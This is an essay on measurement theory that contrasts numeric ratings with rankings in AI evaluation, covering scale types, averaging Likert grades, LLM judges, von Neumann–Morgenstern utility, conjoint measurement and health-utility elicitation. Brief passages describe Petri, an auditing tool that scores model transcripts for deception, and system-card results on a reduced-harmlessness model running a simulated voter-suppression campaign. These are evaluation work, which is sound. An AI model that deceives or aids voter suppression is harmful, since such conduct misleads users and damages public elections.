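# What numeric ratings assume about human values that rankings do not

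## What does a rating claim that a ranking does not?

People who assess AI systems mainly record their judgements as ratings or rankings. A rating gives one item a number or grade on a fixed scale. A ranking, or comparison, puts two or more items in order from better to worse, without recording how much better one is than another. Suppose a chatbot, asked for the capital of France, answers that it is Paris, home of the Eiffel Tower. One person reads only that answer and rates it 4 out of 5. Another compares it with a one-word answer, "Paris", and prefers the longer one. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on how developers train language models, pairs a rating with a comparison much like these.

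A comparison records which of two answers a person thinks is better. It would be the same whether the preferred answer was slightly or vastly better, and whether both answers were excellent or dreadful. A rating places a single answer at a level on a scale, so a 4 out of 5 is one step below the top and three above the bottom. Anyone can then compare that 4 with a 3 that a stranger gave a different answer last year, subtract one from the other, or average them with a thousand other ratings. Anyone who does this assumes that the numbers represent more than order, which a rater's choice of "4" does not guarantee.

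### How evaluators and developers use the two records

Many ratings come from Likert items, questions that people answer by choosing one of a few ordered categories, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers usually code the categories as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The format is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, whose work on it dates from 1932. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), most rubrics for AI agents also use ordered scores of this kind, for example 1 to 5 for helpfulness, safety or coherence.

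The rater is now often a language model, called an LLM judge, which receives an output and a written instruction and returns a score or a choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample prompt for each format, one for giving an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and one for choosing the better of two responses. The format depends partly on the task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests LLM judges on students' mathematics, needs each solution scored on its own, because partial credit for a proof with a missing step does not depend on what another student wrote.

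Safety testing relies on such scores too. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, one model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another model judges the transcript for traits such as deception. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) put each tested model through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts. Its charts show average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

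In training, human judgements usually reach the chatbot through a reward model, a second model that learns from those judgements to give any output a number. Training then tries to raise that number. It looks like a rating, but it is derived mostly from comparisons. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs of answers labelled only as chosen and rejected, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns these wins and losses into scores.

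Developers also convert ratings into rankings and rankings into ratings, so the form of published data is a poor guide to how it was collected. The UltraFeedback dataset pairs highly rated answers with low-rated ones. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that does the reverse. It collects about 30 pairwise judgements per option from a language model, asks about each pair twice with the order swapped, keeps only the judgements that agree, and fits scores to them. A simpler variant asks the model for an integer from 0 to 5. Some methods combine ratings and rankings. For early versions of Claude, people compared two answers on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". This scale records how strongly people preferred an answer, but developers lose that information if they reduce each comparison to chosen and rejected.

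### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

The standard account of what information numbers can convey comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether human sensation could be measured, and ended in disagreement about what measurement is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different types of scale. The types differ in their admissible transformations, which are the ways of changing the numbers that preserve everything the scale represents. The more of these changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers convey.

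| Scale | What the numbers represent | Admissible transformations | Example | Statistics it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Degrees Celsius | Also the mean and standard deviation |
| Ratio | All of this, and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass | Also the coefficient of variation |

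Stevens put a fourth type, the nominal scale, below these. Its numbers serve only as names, like those on footballers' shirts. Numbers that show the size of differences are cardinal, which makes them at least interval-scale. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example, and the utilities that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from choices between gambles are another.

An ordinal number records only an item's place in an order. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) describes a recipe for numbering a person's preferences. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. The second gets a half more if the person prefers it, and half as much otherwise. An item that falls between two others gets their average. Three items might end up with 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The even spacing comes from the recipe, since the person stated only an order, and 1, 100 and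 101 would encode that order just as well.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the idea into a test. A statement about measured values is meaningful if and only if it keeps the same truth value under every admissible transformation. If one day reaches 100 degrees Fahrenheit and the next reaches 110, the ratio of the second temperature to the first is 1.10. In Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is about 1.15, so whether "the ratio is 1.10" is true depends on the scale. But the ratio of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, as it is in Celsius.

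Two means can be compared on an interval scale because changing the unit and zero point preserves their order. If every value x becomes kx + l, with k positive, every mean m becomes km + l. The same change can reverse a comparison between the sum of two days' temperatures and a third day's temperature, because it adds 2l to the sum but only l to the single temperature. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether an operation such as addition is legitimate depends on the whole statement, not just the scale.

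AI evaluators seldom ask what type of scale they are using. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) criticizes the field for rarely engaging with modern measurement theory, and points out that this is a practical problem because the tools of reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis require variables whose scale type is known.

### Two systems and five grades

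Suppose evaluators give system A the grades 3 and 3, and system B the grades 1 and 4, on a five-grade scale. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If we relabel the five grades 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, their order stays the same. A's mean is still 3, but B's grades become 1 and 10, so B now has the higher mean, 5.5, although no evaluator has changed a judgement. If the grades carry only order, both sets of labels are equally valid, so the grades can't establish which system has the higher mean.

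A little algebra shows what the original claim depended on. Write f(3) for the number that stands for grade 3, and so on. A leads exactly when

2f(3) > f(1) + f(4), or equivalently f(3) − f(1) > f(4) − f(3).

Anyone who calls A better on average is therefore claiming that the two steps from grade 1 to grade 3 are together worth more than the single step from 3 to 4. This is true under the usual labels, where the differences are 2 and 1, but false under the new labels, where they are 2 and 7.

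The new labels could fit a real user's values. If an answer needs a grade of 4 before a company can use it without editing, the step from 3 to 4 is worth more to that company than all the steps below it. If grade 1 instead marks an answer that could get someone hurt, the biggest step is from 1 to 2, and A's lead grows even though the evaluators' grades are the same.

Some averages of ordinal grades are still useful. If A had received 3 and 4, and B 1 and 3, A would have the higher average under any relabelling that keeps the grades in order, because A's worse grade beats B's worse grade and A's better grade beats B's better one. Stevens was also less strict than the rule suggests. He held that means on ordinal scales are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that their frequent usefulness gives them a "pragmatic sanction". How unequal the steps are on real scales is an empirical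 question, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that the argument over averaging Likert data has gone on for nearly a century.

Medians require fewer assumptions, because the same item stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the median score of eight attempts at running a simulated influence campaign, on a rubric with a maximum of 32. In a voter-suppression scenario, a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training had a median of 29.5, compared with 23.5 for the corresponding version of Claude Opus 5. These medians still depend on more than the order of the scores, because the median of eight scores is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, and a purely ordinal scale has no midpoints.

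Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordered grades as unordered categories. *Measurement Without Validity* criticizes Fleiss' kappa, a common index of agreement between raters, for doing this. The index counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which on a safety rubric hides the difference between minor and serious disagreements.

### What averaging takes for granted

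Equal steps are only the first of the assumptions that averaging adds. There are five:

1. The steps are equal. Going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* finds no prima facie reason to believe this even of neighbouring steps on a seven-point agreement scale.
2. All raters use one scale. A 4 from a severe rater stands for the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one.
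3. All tasks use one scale. A 4 for a poem is worth as much as a 4 for a tax calculation.
4. Context leaves the number alone. The answer would have got its 4 after a run of poor answers and also after a run of brilliant ones.
5. The scale is stable over time, so that a 4 from March and a 4 from September mean the same.

If v is the quality of an answer and f(v) is the grade it gets, averaging grades assumes that f is a straight line, and the same line for every rater, task, setting and date. A careful design can weaken this assumption. When the same raters score both systems on the same tasks, a rater who takes a point off every answer lowers both means equally, so the difference between the systems stays the same. When a different panel scores each system, a harsher panel can change that difference.

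*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which only the second assumption fails. A worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. An LLM judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two agree perfectly on the order, but the worker accepts three of the five summaries and the judge accepts none. Measuring the share of acceptable answers requires everyone to put the line in the same place, even though it doesn't require equal steps between ratings.

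LLM judges can order answers fairly well and still be far off on how many are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 set-ups of LLM judges with ratings by workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation, on 4,501 test ratings. Where workers had scored two answers to the same task differently, 25 of the 33 set-ups ordered them with at least 60% accuracy, counting ties as half. Yet their estimates of the share of acceptable answers ran from 3.0% to 97.9%, against 61.1% for the workers. Matching the workers' average score would not have guaranteed a correct share either. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its scores bunched near the acceptance line, and its estimate of the acceptable share was 17.3 percentage points too high.

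It is generous to say these judges got the order right. The best near-complete set-up reached 65.8%, while a simple statistical model trained on workers' ratings, using only the words in each answer, reached 64.3%. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement over order is noise in the workers' scores. But even perfect agreement on order would put no limit on disagreement about averages, because multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant preserves every comparison within that task but can move its mean to any value.

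Anthropic similarly warns that the absolute values in its Petri charts depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary, so the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other. That is sensible, but comparing average scores still assumes that equal differences in score matter equally. One transcript at 0.9 and two at 0 have the same average as three at 0.3, but someone worried about rare, serious deception may well not consider them equivalent.

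### What rankings take for granted

A comparison avoids much of this because one rater judges both answers on the same task, usually in one sitting, so whatever makes that rater severe affects both answers. *From Weights to Words* similarly prefers pairwise judging because each judgement is local, so drift in a model's scoring from one option to the next matters less.

Comparisons can preserve an order that ratings lose, because two ratings give a ranking only when the numbers differ. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found identical judge scores for 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. In another test, with GPT-5 as the judge, 3,662 pairs had tied scores although the reference standard favoured one response. When asked directly which response was better, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

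Rankings also require assumptions, including that the items can be compared at all. If one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, a person may find neither better without finding them equal. On a form that offers no tie, like the eight-point scale for early Claude, the person must still pick one. Once a developer has reduced the answer to chosen and rejected, a reluctant pick looks the same as a confident one. Comparisons also depend on context and time. Lambert's list of weak points in preference data includes that preferences shift during and after labelling and depend on how someone frames the question.

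The other assumption is consistency. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and their preference between two answers should not change when the answers swap places on the screen. LLM judges often break both rules, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles in their comparisons a pervasive problem. A cycle is worse than a noisy rating in one respect, because no numbers can represent it, even if only their order matters. They would have to satisfy f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A). Ratings never produce cycles because numbers are always ordered, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that the rater's preferences are consistent. Likewise, when developers fit scores to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, it gives each answer a single number, which produces a consistent order even when the original judgements contained a cycle.

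## When does a number for value mean more than a rank?

Suppose an editor prefers a polished draft to a usable one, and a usable one to a rough one. If only that order matters, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent it as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. The economist Vilfredo Pareto and his successors argued in the early twentieth century that the theory of consumer demand needs no more than such an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, split their doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: that a utility function, which gives each option a number, only represents preferences; that preferences only put options in order; and that choices reveal only that order.

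People may prefer some things by more than others, so one can accept the claim about utility and still deny that preferences are only an order. To learn how much more, we have to ask the editor for more than a ranking of three drafts. We could ask for preferences between gambles, judgements that one improvement is larger than another, or a ranking of options that combine several qualities. Each can fix an interval scale if the answers satisfy certain conditions. On the usual view, which Baccelli questions in a later paper, differences in utility are meaningful only if they have some such source or we simply assume that they are.

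### Preferences between gambles

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with gambles, which deliver each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four axioms, which for any gambles A, B and C amount to the following:

1. Completeness. The person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
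2. Transitivity. If the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence. The person prefers A to B exactly when they prefer a chance p of A to the same chance of B, with C as the result otherwise in both cases, for any p above zero.

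The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, that people are indifferent between two gambles that give the same rewards with the same probabilities, even if one has several stages. This assumption is usually implicit in versions with four axioms.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if some function u gives each outcome x a number such that

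the person prefers gamble P to gamble Q exactly when Σ P(x)u(x) > Σ Q(x)u(x).

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the two gambles, and the sums are their expected utilities. Another function u′ gives the same ranking of gambles by expected utility if and only if u′ = au + b, where a is positive. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius.

To find the editor's numbers, we can set the rough draft at 0 and the polished one at 1. We then offer a choice between a guaranteed usable draft and a gamble on the polished or the rough one, and vary the chances until the editor is indifferent. If that happens at an 80% chance of the polished draft, the usable one has a utility of 0.8. The method also works for utilities outside the range of 0 to 1. If the editor is indifferent between the polished draft and a coin flip between a brilliant draft and the rough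 one, the brilliant draft has a utility of 2.

Squaring these numbers would keep the drafts in the same order but misstate how the editor values gambles. The usable draft would fall to 0.64, while an 80% chance of the polished one would still be worth 0.8, so the editor would wrongly appear to prefer the gamble.

The method may look circular because it finds the editor's utilities by assuming that the editor maximises expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that scientists always measure what they can't observe by assuming how it relates to what they can observe, and that this assumption can fail. The method finds no utility function for an editor whose choices break the axioms.

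Baccelli and Mongin point out that u is an interval scale only for someone who represents the value of a gamble as an average over its outcomes, a qualification that many economists missed in the postwar debates. Without that requirement, one could also represent the value of gambles by the exponential of their expected utility, which ranks them in the same order. People who average ratings have already accepted the requirement. To a user, a chatbot whose answers vary in quality is a gamble, and its mean rating is its expected utility if the ratings are the user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

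The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a person may not believe them. Frank Ramsey sketched a solution in 1926. He looked for an event so neutral that a person does not mind whether they get the better of two prizes if it happens or if it doesn't. For that person, the event has a probability of one half. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried this in a 1957 experiment, but their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the researchers used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces instead.

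### Judgements about the size of an improvement

Pareto himself noticed that a consumer might know whether moving from one basket of goods to another brings more satisfaction than moving from a third to a fourth. He thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. The economist Oskar Lange took them up in 1934, and the mathematician Franz Alt gave them axioms in 1936. The aim is a function u for which

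the step from x to w is at least as large as the step from z to y exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky gave what is now the standard treatment in 1971. In plain words, it has five conditions:

1. The person can put all steps between options in a complete and transitive order.
2. Reversing two steps reverses their order. If going from x to w gains at least as much as going from z to y, then going back from w to x loses at least as much as going back from y to z.
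3. Steps add up. If each of two successive steps is at least as large as its counterpart in another pair of successive steps, the whole journey is at least as large as the other.
4. The options are varied enough that one can always mark off, inside a larger step, a step equal to a given smaller one.
5. No step is infinitely larger than another. Enough repetitions of a small step will cover any large one.

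When all five requirements hold, u exists and is unique up to au + b. Uniqueness depends heavily on the requirement of varied options. If an editor has only three drafts and says that going from rough to usable is the larger of the two steps, the utilities could be 0, 0.8 and 1 or 0, 0.6 and 1.

A partial ordering of steps can still be enough for a particular purpose. In the earlier example of two systems, the order of their means depended only on whether the step from grade 1 to grade 3 was larger than the step from 3 to 4. A rater who can order those two steps can tell which system has the higher mean without an interval scale.

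The economist R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that such judgements cannot appear in a person's choices, so only introspection or questioning could support them. Suppes and Muriel Winet replied in 1955 with choices that might reveal them. One could ask whether someone would pay more, or work harder, to replace x with w than to replace z with y, or one could watch trades. Their example was a housewife with a toaster and a waxer, who must decide whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender.

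Baccelli and Mongin point out drawbacks of both methods. The amount a person would pay for a swap measures its size only if the person ranks amounts of money in the same way whatever goods they hold, and if some amount of money exactly balances each difference between goods. Trades avoid money, but to learn about losses an experimenter has to force people to choose between two changes for the worse. As of 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried either method.

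Choice frequencies are another way to compare differences in value. If a person picks w over x more often than y over z, we can take the difference between w and x to be larger. The Bradley–Terry model produces its scores from such frequencies. But they measure how reliably people tell two options apart, which need not match how much they care. Nearly everyone would prefer an essay to the same essay with one extra typo, though the improvement is tiny. Two very different essays on a divisive subject might split readers evenly, even though each reader has a strong preference.

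### Rankings of options with several qualities

Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed in 1964 that a mere ranking can reveal the size of steps if the options combine two or more qualities. Their method is called additive conjoint measurement. Suppose someone ranks nine kinds of answer from 1, the worst, to 9, the best:

| | Confusing | Readable | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | 1 | 2 | 4 |
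| Partly right | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Fully right | 5 | 8 | 9 |

This person ranks a fully right but confusing answer (5) below one that is partly right and readable (6). If accuracy and clarity contribute separately to the total, going from partly to fully right is worth less than going from confusing to readable. But the person ranks a fully right, readable answer (8) above a partly right, lucid one (7), so the same gain in accuracy is worth more than going from readable to lucid. The first step in clarity is therefore worth more than the second, and we can infer this without asking the person how much better any answer was. Adding scores of 0, 8 and 13 for accuracy to scores of 0, 6 and 10 for clarity reproduces the order of the whole table.

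No such scores exist for some rankings. Swap the 4 and the 5, so that a mostly wrong but lucid answer beats a fully right but confusing one. The numbers still rise along every row and down every column, so nothing looks amiss. Yet write f for the accuracy scores and g for the clarity scores, and the table requires

f(partly) + g(confusing) > f(wrong) + g(readable), because 3 beats 2, and

f(fully) + g(readable) > f(partly) + g(lucid), because 8 beats 7.

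If we add the two lines, f(partly) and g(readable) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving f(fully) + g(confusing) > f(wrong) + g(lucid). The swapped table contradicts this inequality. This test is called double cancellation, and no additive scores can represent a ranking that fails it.

A simpler condition, independence, requires the clarity levels to be ranked in the same order at every level of accuracy. It could easily fail for AI answers. Someone might want a wrong answer to be confusing, because a clear one would persuade more readers. A rubric that adds points for accuracy to points for clarity would misrepresent that person's preferences whatever numbers it used.

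Fixing the numbers completely requires more than passing double cancellation on nine cells. The levels must also be fine enough to match any step in one quality with a step in the other, and no step may be infinitely larger than another. The only arbitrary choices left are then a unit shared by both scales and a zero point for each. Qualities can also combine by other rules. In Rizza's example of rats solving problems, the psychologist Clark Hull's theory adds a score for hunger to a score for the food reward and multiplies the sum by a score for prior learning.

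Some measurement theorists deny that conjoint measurement can get so much from order alone. A paper quoted in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* argues that magnitudes of this kind are accessible only through associated quantitative indicators, and that the method therefore loses its supposed advantage over older, indirect forms of measurement.

### One person, two scales

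Gambles and judgements of improvement can give different numbers for the same editor, even if the editor never breaks an axiom. If the editor considers the step from rough to usable as large as the step from usable to polished, judgements of improvement put the three drafts at 0, 0.5 and 1. But the gambles put them at 0, 0.8 and 1, because on deadline day the editor would not give up a usable draft and risk a rough one for less than an 80% chance of a polished one.

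The difference between the two scales can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose one chatbot always delivers a usable draft, while another delivers a polished draft 60% of the time and a rough one otherwise. The second chatbot has the higher average on the scale from improvements, 0.6 against 0.5, but the first has the higher average on the scale from gambles, 0.8 against 0.6. The editor would choose the first chatbot.

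Economists after the war often missed this because the algebra of gambles is so suggestive. If someone prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between y and x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), and so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Many concluded from the inequality that the person prefers w to x by more than they prefer y to z. The inequality is correct, but that conclusion assumes only strength of preference affects how people judge gambles. If v measures strength of preference and the gambles give u = h(v), the two scales agree only when h is a straight line. An option halfway between two others in strength of preference would then have to be exactly as good as a coin flip between them. The editor's usable draft is halfway, but it is better than the coin flip. *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, by Bouyssou and Vansnick, gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the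 scales to agree.

Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying the peculiar sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, in a 1954 article on classic and current notions of "measurable utility". Older economists had used the word to mean the strength of a satisfaction, which a person knows by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers come from choices between gambles and are used to predict more such choices. Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, quotes Ellsberg's principle that "A 'thing' is 'what is measured by a particular operation'". By this principle, the two utilities are different things because they are measured in different ways.

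Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued correctly that gambling is a "natural" operation that restricts the possible scales exactly as much as Pareto's comparisons would, but two scales can each be unique up to au + b and still disagree. Ellsberg's principle, taken literally, is too strict, since it would mean that mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different things. Physicists had good reasons to treat those instruments as measuring the same temperature, but nobody has comparable reasons for equating the editor's two scales. An evaluator who asks for a rating from 1 to 5 seldom says which of the two scales the rater should use.

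### Values that resist a single scale

Suppose someone holds that no amount of style outweighs a rights violation. They prefer a polished report (A) to a clumsy one (B), and they prefer either to a polished report that exposes a stranger's medical records (C). Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, but this person would prefer B to any gamble that risks C, however small the chance.

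No utility function can represent these preferences. If u(A) is 1 and u(C) is 0, then u(B) must exceed every number below 1, because the person prefers B to any gamble between A and C, even one with a 99.9999% chance of A. So u(B) must be at least 1, which would make the clumsy report at least as good as the polished one, but the person prefers the polished one. Two numbers would work, one for the probability of a violation and one for style, if style were used only to break ties. This is called lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter before looking at the second.

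Rankings can represent lexical priorities, because A, B, C is a valid order. Grades of 5, 4 and 1 record the same order, but averaging them causes a problem, because four reports that improve from 4 to 5 then exactly offset one that falls from 5 to 1.

Probably few people have lexical priorities. Most of us cross a road to buy coffee, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure. If the holder of this view would accept a chance of up to one in a million of exposing the records in exchange for better style, continuity still holds, and the loss from the violation is a million times as large as the gain in style. With A at 5 and B at 4, C would then belong at −999,995. A five-point scale with equal steps can express neither this value nor an absolute priority. A defender of the priority could reply that it applies to known violations and not remote risks, but then we could no longer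 use it to choose between AI systems that each carry some risk.

A finite table of rankings also can't distinguish an absolute priority from a large weight. If someone always puts accuracy before clarity, their ranking still satisfies double cancellation, because adding accuracy scores of 0, 10 and 20 to clarity scores of 0, 1 and 2 reproduces it.

Incomparable goods, like the kind answer and the accurate one in the earlier example, cause a different problem. Philosophers test whether a person who prefers neither considers them equal by slightly improving one, for example by making the kind answer a little kinder. If the person considered the two equal, they must now consider the improved answer better than the accurate one. If they still can't say which is better, they never considered the two equal, and their preferences violate completeness.

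Rankings, like ratings, need completeness and transitivity, even when the outcomes involve no chance. Ranking such outcomes doesn't require continuity or independence, which concern gambles, and experiments have found that many people violate independence. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, a utility function can agree with all the preferences a person has even if the person cannot compare some options. The function still gives those options numbers, so it orders or ties them even though the person has done neither. A comparison form can avoid this by adding a "cannot compare" button, but a rating form has no obvious place for one, because a rater who gives both answers a 4 has in effect called them equal.

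### Is value a quantity at all?

A person who writes down a 4 has passed none of these tests. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists routinely skip them. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building a procedure to measure it. Psychologists built the procedures but, helped by Stevens's broad definition of measurement, neglected to show that the attributes were quantitative.

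Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that an attribute can be ordered without being a quantity. An attribute is ordered if its levels stand in a transitive, asymmetric and connected relation of more and less. For it to be a quantity, its levels must also add, so that one level can consist of two others. The claim that a particular attribute is a quantity is therefore an empirical hypothesis. Michell calls psychometrics, the study of mental tests, pathological because psychometricians accept this hypothesis without evidence and hardly notice that they do.

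The most serious reply comes from users of item response models. In the simplest of these, Georg Rasch's, the probability that a person solves a test item depends on the person's ability θ minus the item's difficulty δ:

P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)).

The model's formula makes sense only if ability is quantitative, so Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argue that testing the model against data also tests that assumption. Michell replies that test builders usually discard items that fit badly, and that discarding enough of them can make almost any model fit. A proper test would apply the cancellation conditions to the comparisons that the order of people and items does not settle, such as an able person's chance of getting a hard item right against a weaker person's chance with an easy one.

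He also finds it paradoxical that, under the model, better observation would yield less measurement. If all error disappeared, each person would solve every item up to their level and none above it, and the results would only put people and items in order. The same holds for the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula with the scores of two answers in place of ability and difficulty. If raters never disagreed, every win rate would be 0 or 1, and no finite difference in score would fit. This does not refute the models, because errors of constant size could serve as a unit of measurement. But the claim that errors are the same size all along the scale is a further hypothesis, which also needs evidence.

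Robert Mokken's models assume only that the chance of solving an item rises with ability and that the curves for different items don't cross. They put people in order, which is enough for many uses of tests. Susan Embretson concedes that most psychological attributes have "no natural metric" but defends Rasch's intervals because those of the same size always correspond to the same difference in the log-likelihood of solving an item. Michell thinks this makes the model useful but gives no reason to believe that ability is quantitative. *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* argues that psychometrics and the theory of scales each deal with only part of measurement, so a researcher can consistently accept both.

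Embretson's defence works for claims about what her intervals describe. A score for AI answers could be a true interval scale of the log-odds that users accept them, and a developer who wants to forecast acceptance would need nothing else. But it would not show that equal gains in log-odds benefit users equally. Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, observes that measurement theory turned such questions into scientific problems, which psychologists have conspicuously failed to take up.

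## Which questions reveal how much better one outcome is?

Health economists have to compare treatments that do different kinds of good. One drug might add a year of healthy life, while another relieves ten years of back pain. To put both on one scale, economists multiply the years a person lives by a weight for their health, with 0 for a state as bad as being dead and 1 for full health. The result is measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. If life with back pain has a weight of 0.7, ten years of it come to 7 QALYs. Relieving the pain completely then adds 3 QALYs, against 1 for the drug that adds a healthy year.

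The comparison depends on the 0.7, which a ranking of health states can't supply. Economists have several ways of asking people for such numbers, and they have often used more than one with the same people.

### Four ways to ask

The editor's choice between a guaranteed usable draft and a gamble was a standard gamble, the method that follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In the health version, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, the utility of living with the illness is the chance of success at which the person is indifferent between the two options. Someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death to be rid of back pain therefore gives life with back pain a utility of 0.8. This calculation assumes that people take probabilities at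 face value and maximise expected utility.

In the time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up for better health, rather than what risk they would take. In an example from *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a person who expects to live 20 more years would give up 10 of them for perfect health, so the illness has a utility of 0.5. In general, if x healthy years are as good as t years with the illness, its utility is x/t. Interviewers often fix t at 10 years and vary x, as in *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a skin disease.

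Dividing x by t assumes that every year of life is worth the same. If L(n) is the value of living n years, indifference means that u(illness) × L(t) = L(x), so the utility is L(x)/L(t). If later years matter less, and L grows with the square root of the number of years, the person who gave up 10 years out of 20 has a utility of √10/√20, or about 0.71, instead of 0.5.

A visual analogue scale is a line on which people mark how good a state is. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* used a 100 mm line from death to perfect health, so a mark at 65 mm would mean 0.65. People don't have to give up safety, years or money, which makes this method the closest to rating an answer from 1 to 5. It assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in value.

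Ratings also depend on what the ends of the line represent. *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease* used "the worst health you can imagine" as the bottom. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, participants put their favourite of four states at the top and their least favourite at the bottom, then placed the other two in between. With those instructions, replacing the worst state with a much worse one should raise the ratings of the middle two, even if participants' views of them haven't changed.

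Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for an outcome. Economists measure it with surveys, a method called contingent valuation, usually for things that nobody buys or sells. Someone who would pay at most $40 to protect one marsh and $120 to protect another values the second three times as much, provided each dollar is worth the same to them. Comparing people also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Surveyors can ask for an amount, or name a price and ask whether the person would pay it. In the second format, they give different people different prices and estimate values from how acceptance falls as the price rises.

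### One illness, several numbers

No method has become the standard. In *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, Morimoto and Fukui (2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999. They found that time trade-offs accounted for 40% of uses, rating scales for 31% and standard gambles for 29%.

The method used to measure a health state's utility affects the result. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) analysed answers from 97 students in Rotterdam, who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. For each of three health states, the standard gamble gave a higher average utility than the time trade-off, by 0.085, 0.101 and 0.128. The worst state, which included severe pain, had a utility of 0.518 by the gamble and 0.390 by the trade-off. Curing it for 20 years would therefore add 9.6 QALYs by the gamble and 12.2 by the trade-off,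 a difference large enough to change whether a costly drug looks worth buying.

Visual analogue scales often give lower numbers than gambles. They did so in every scenario in *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, a study of two ways to remove the thyroid gland. But some methods agree on average. *Disparities between Ophthalmologists and Patients in Estimating Quality of Life* found no significant overall difference between time trade-offs and a rating scale among 109 patients with diabetic eye disease, although the averages did differ for patients with the best eyesight. Averages can also match when individual patients answer the two questions quite differently.

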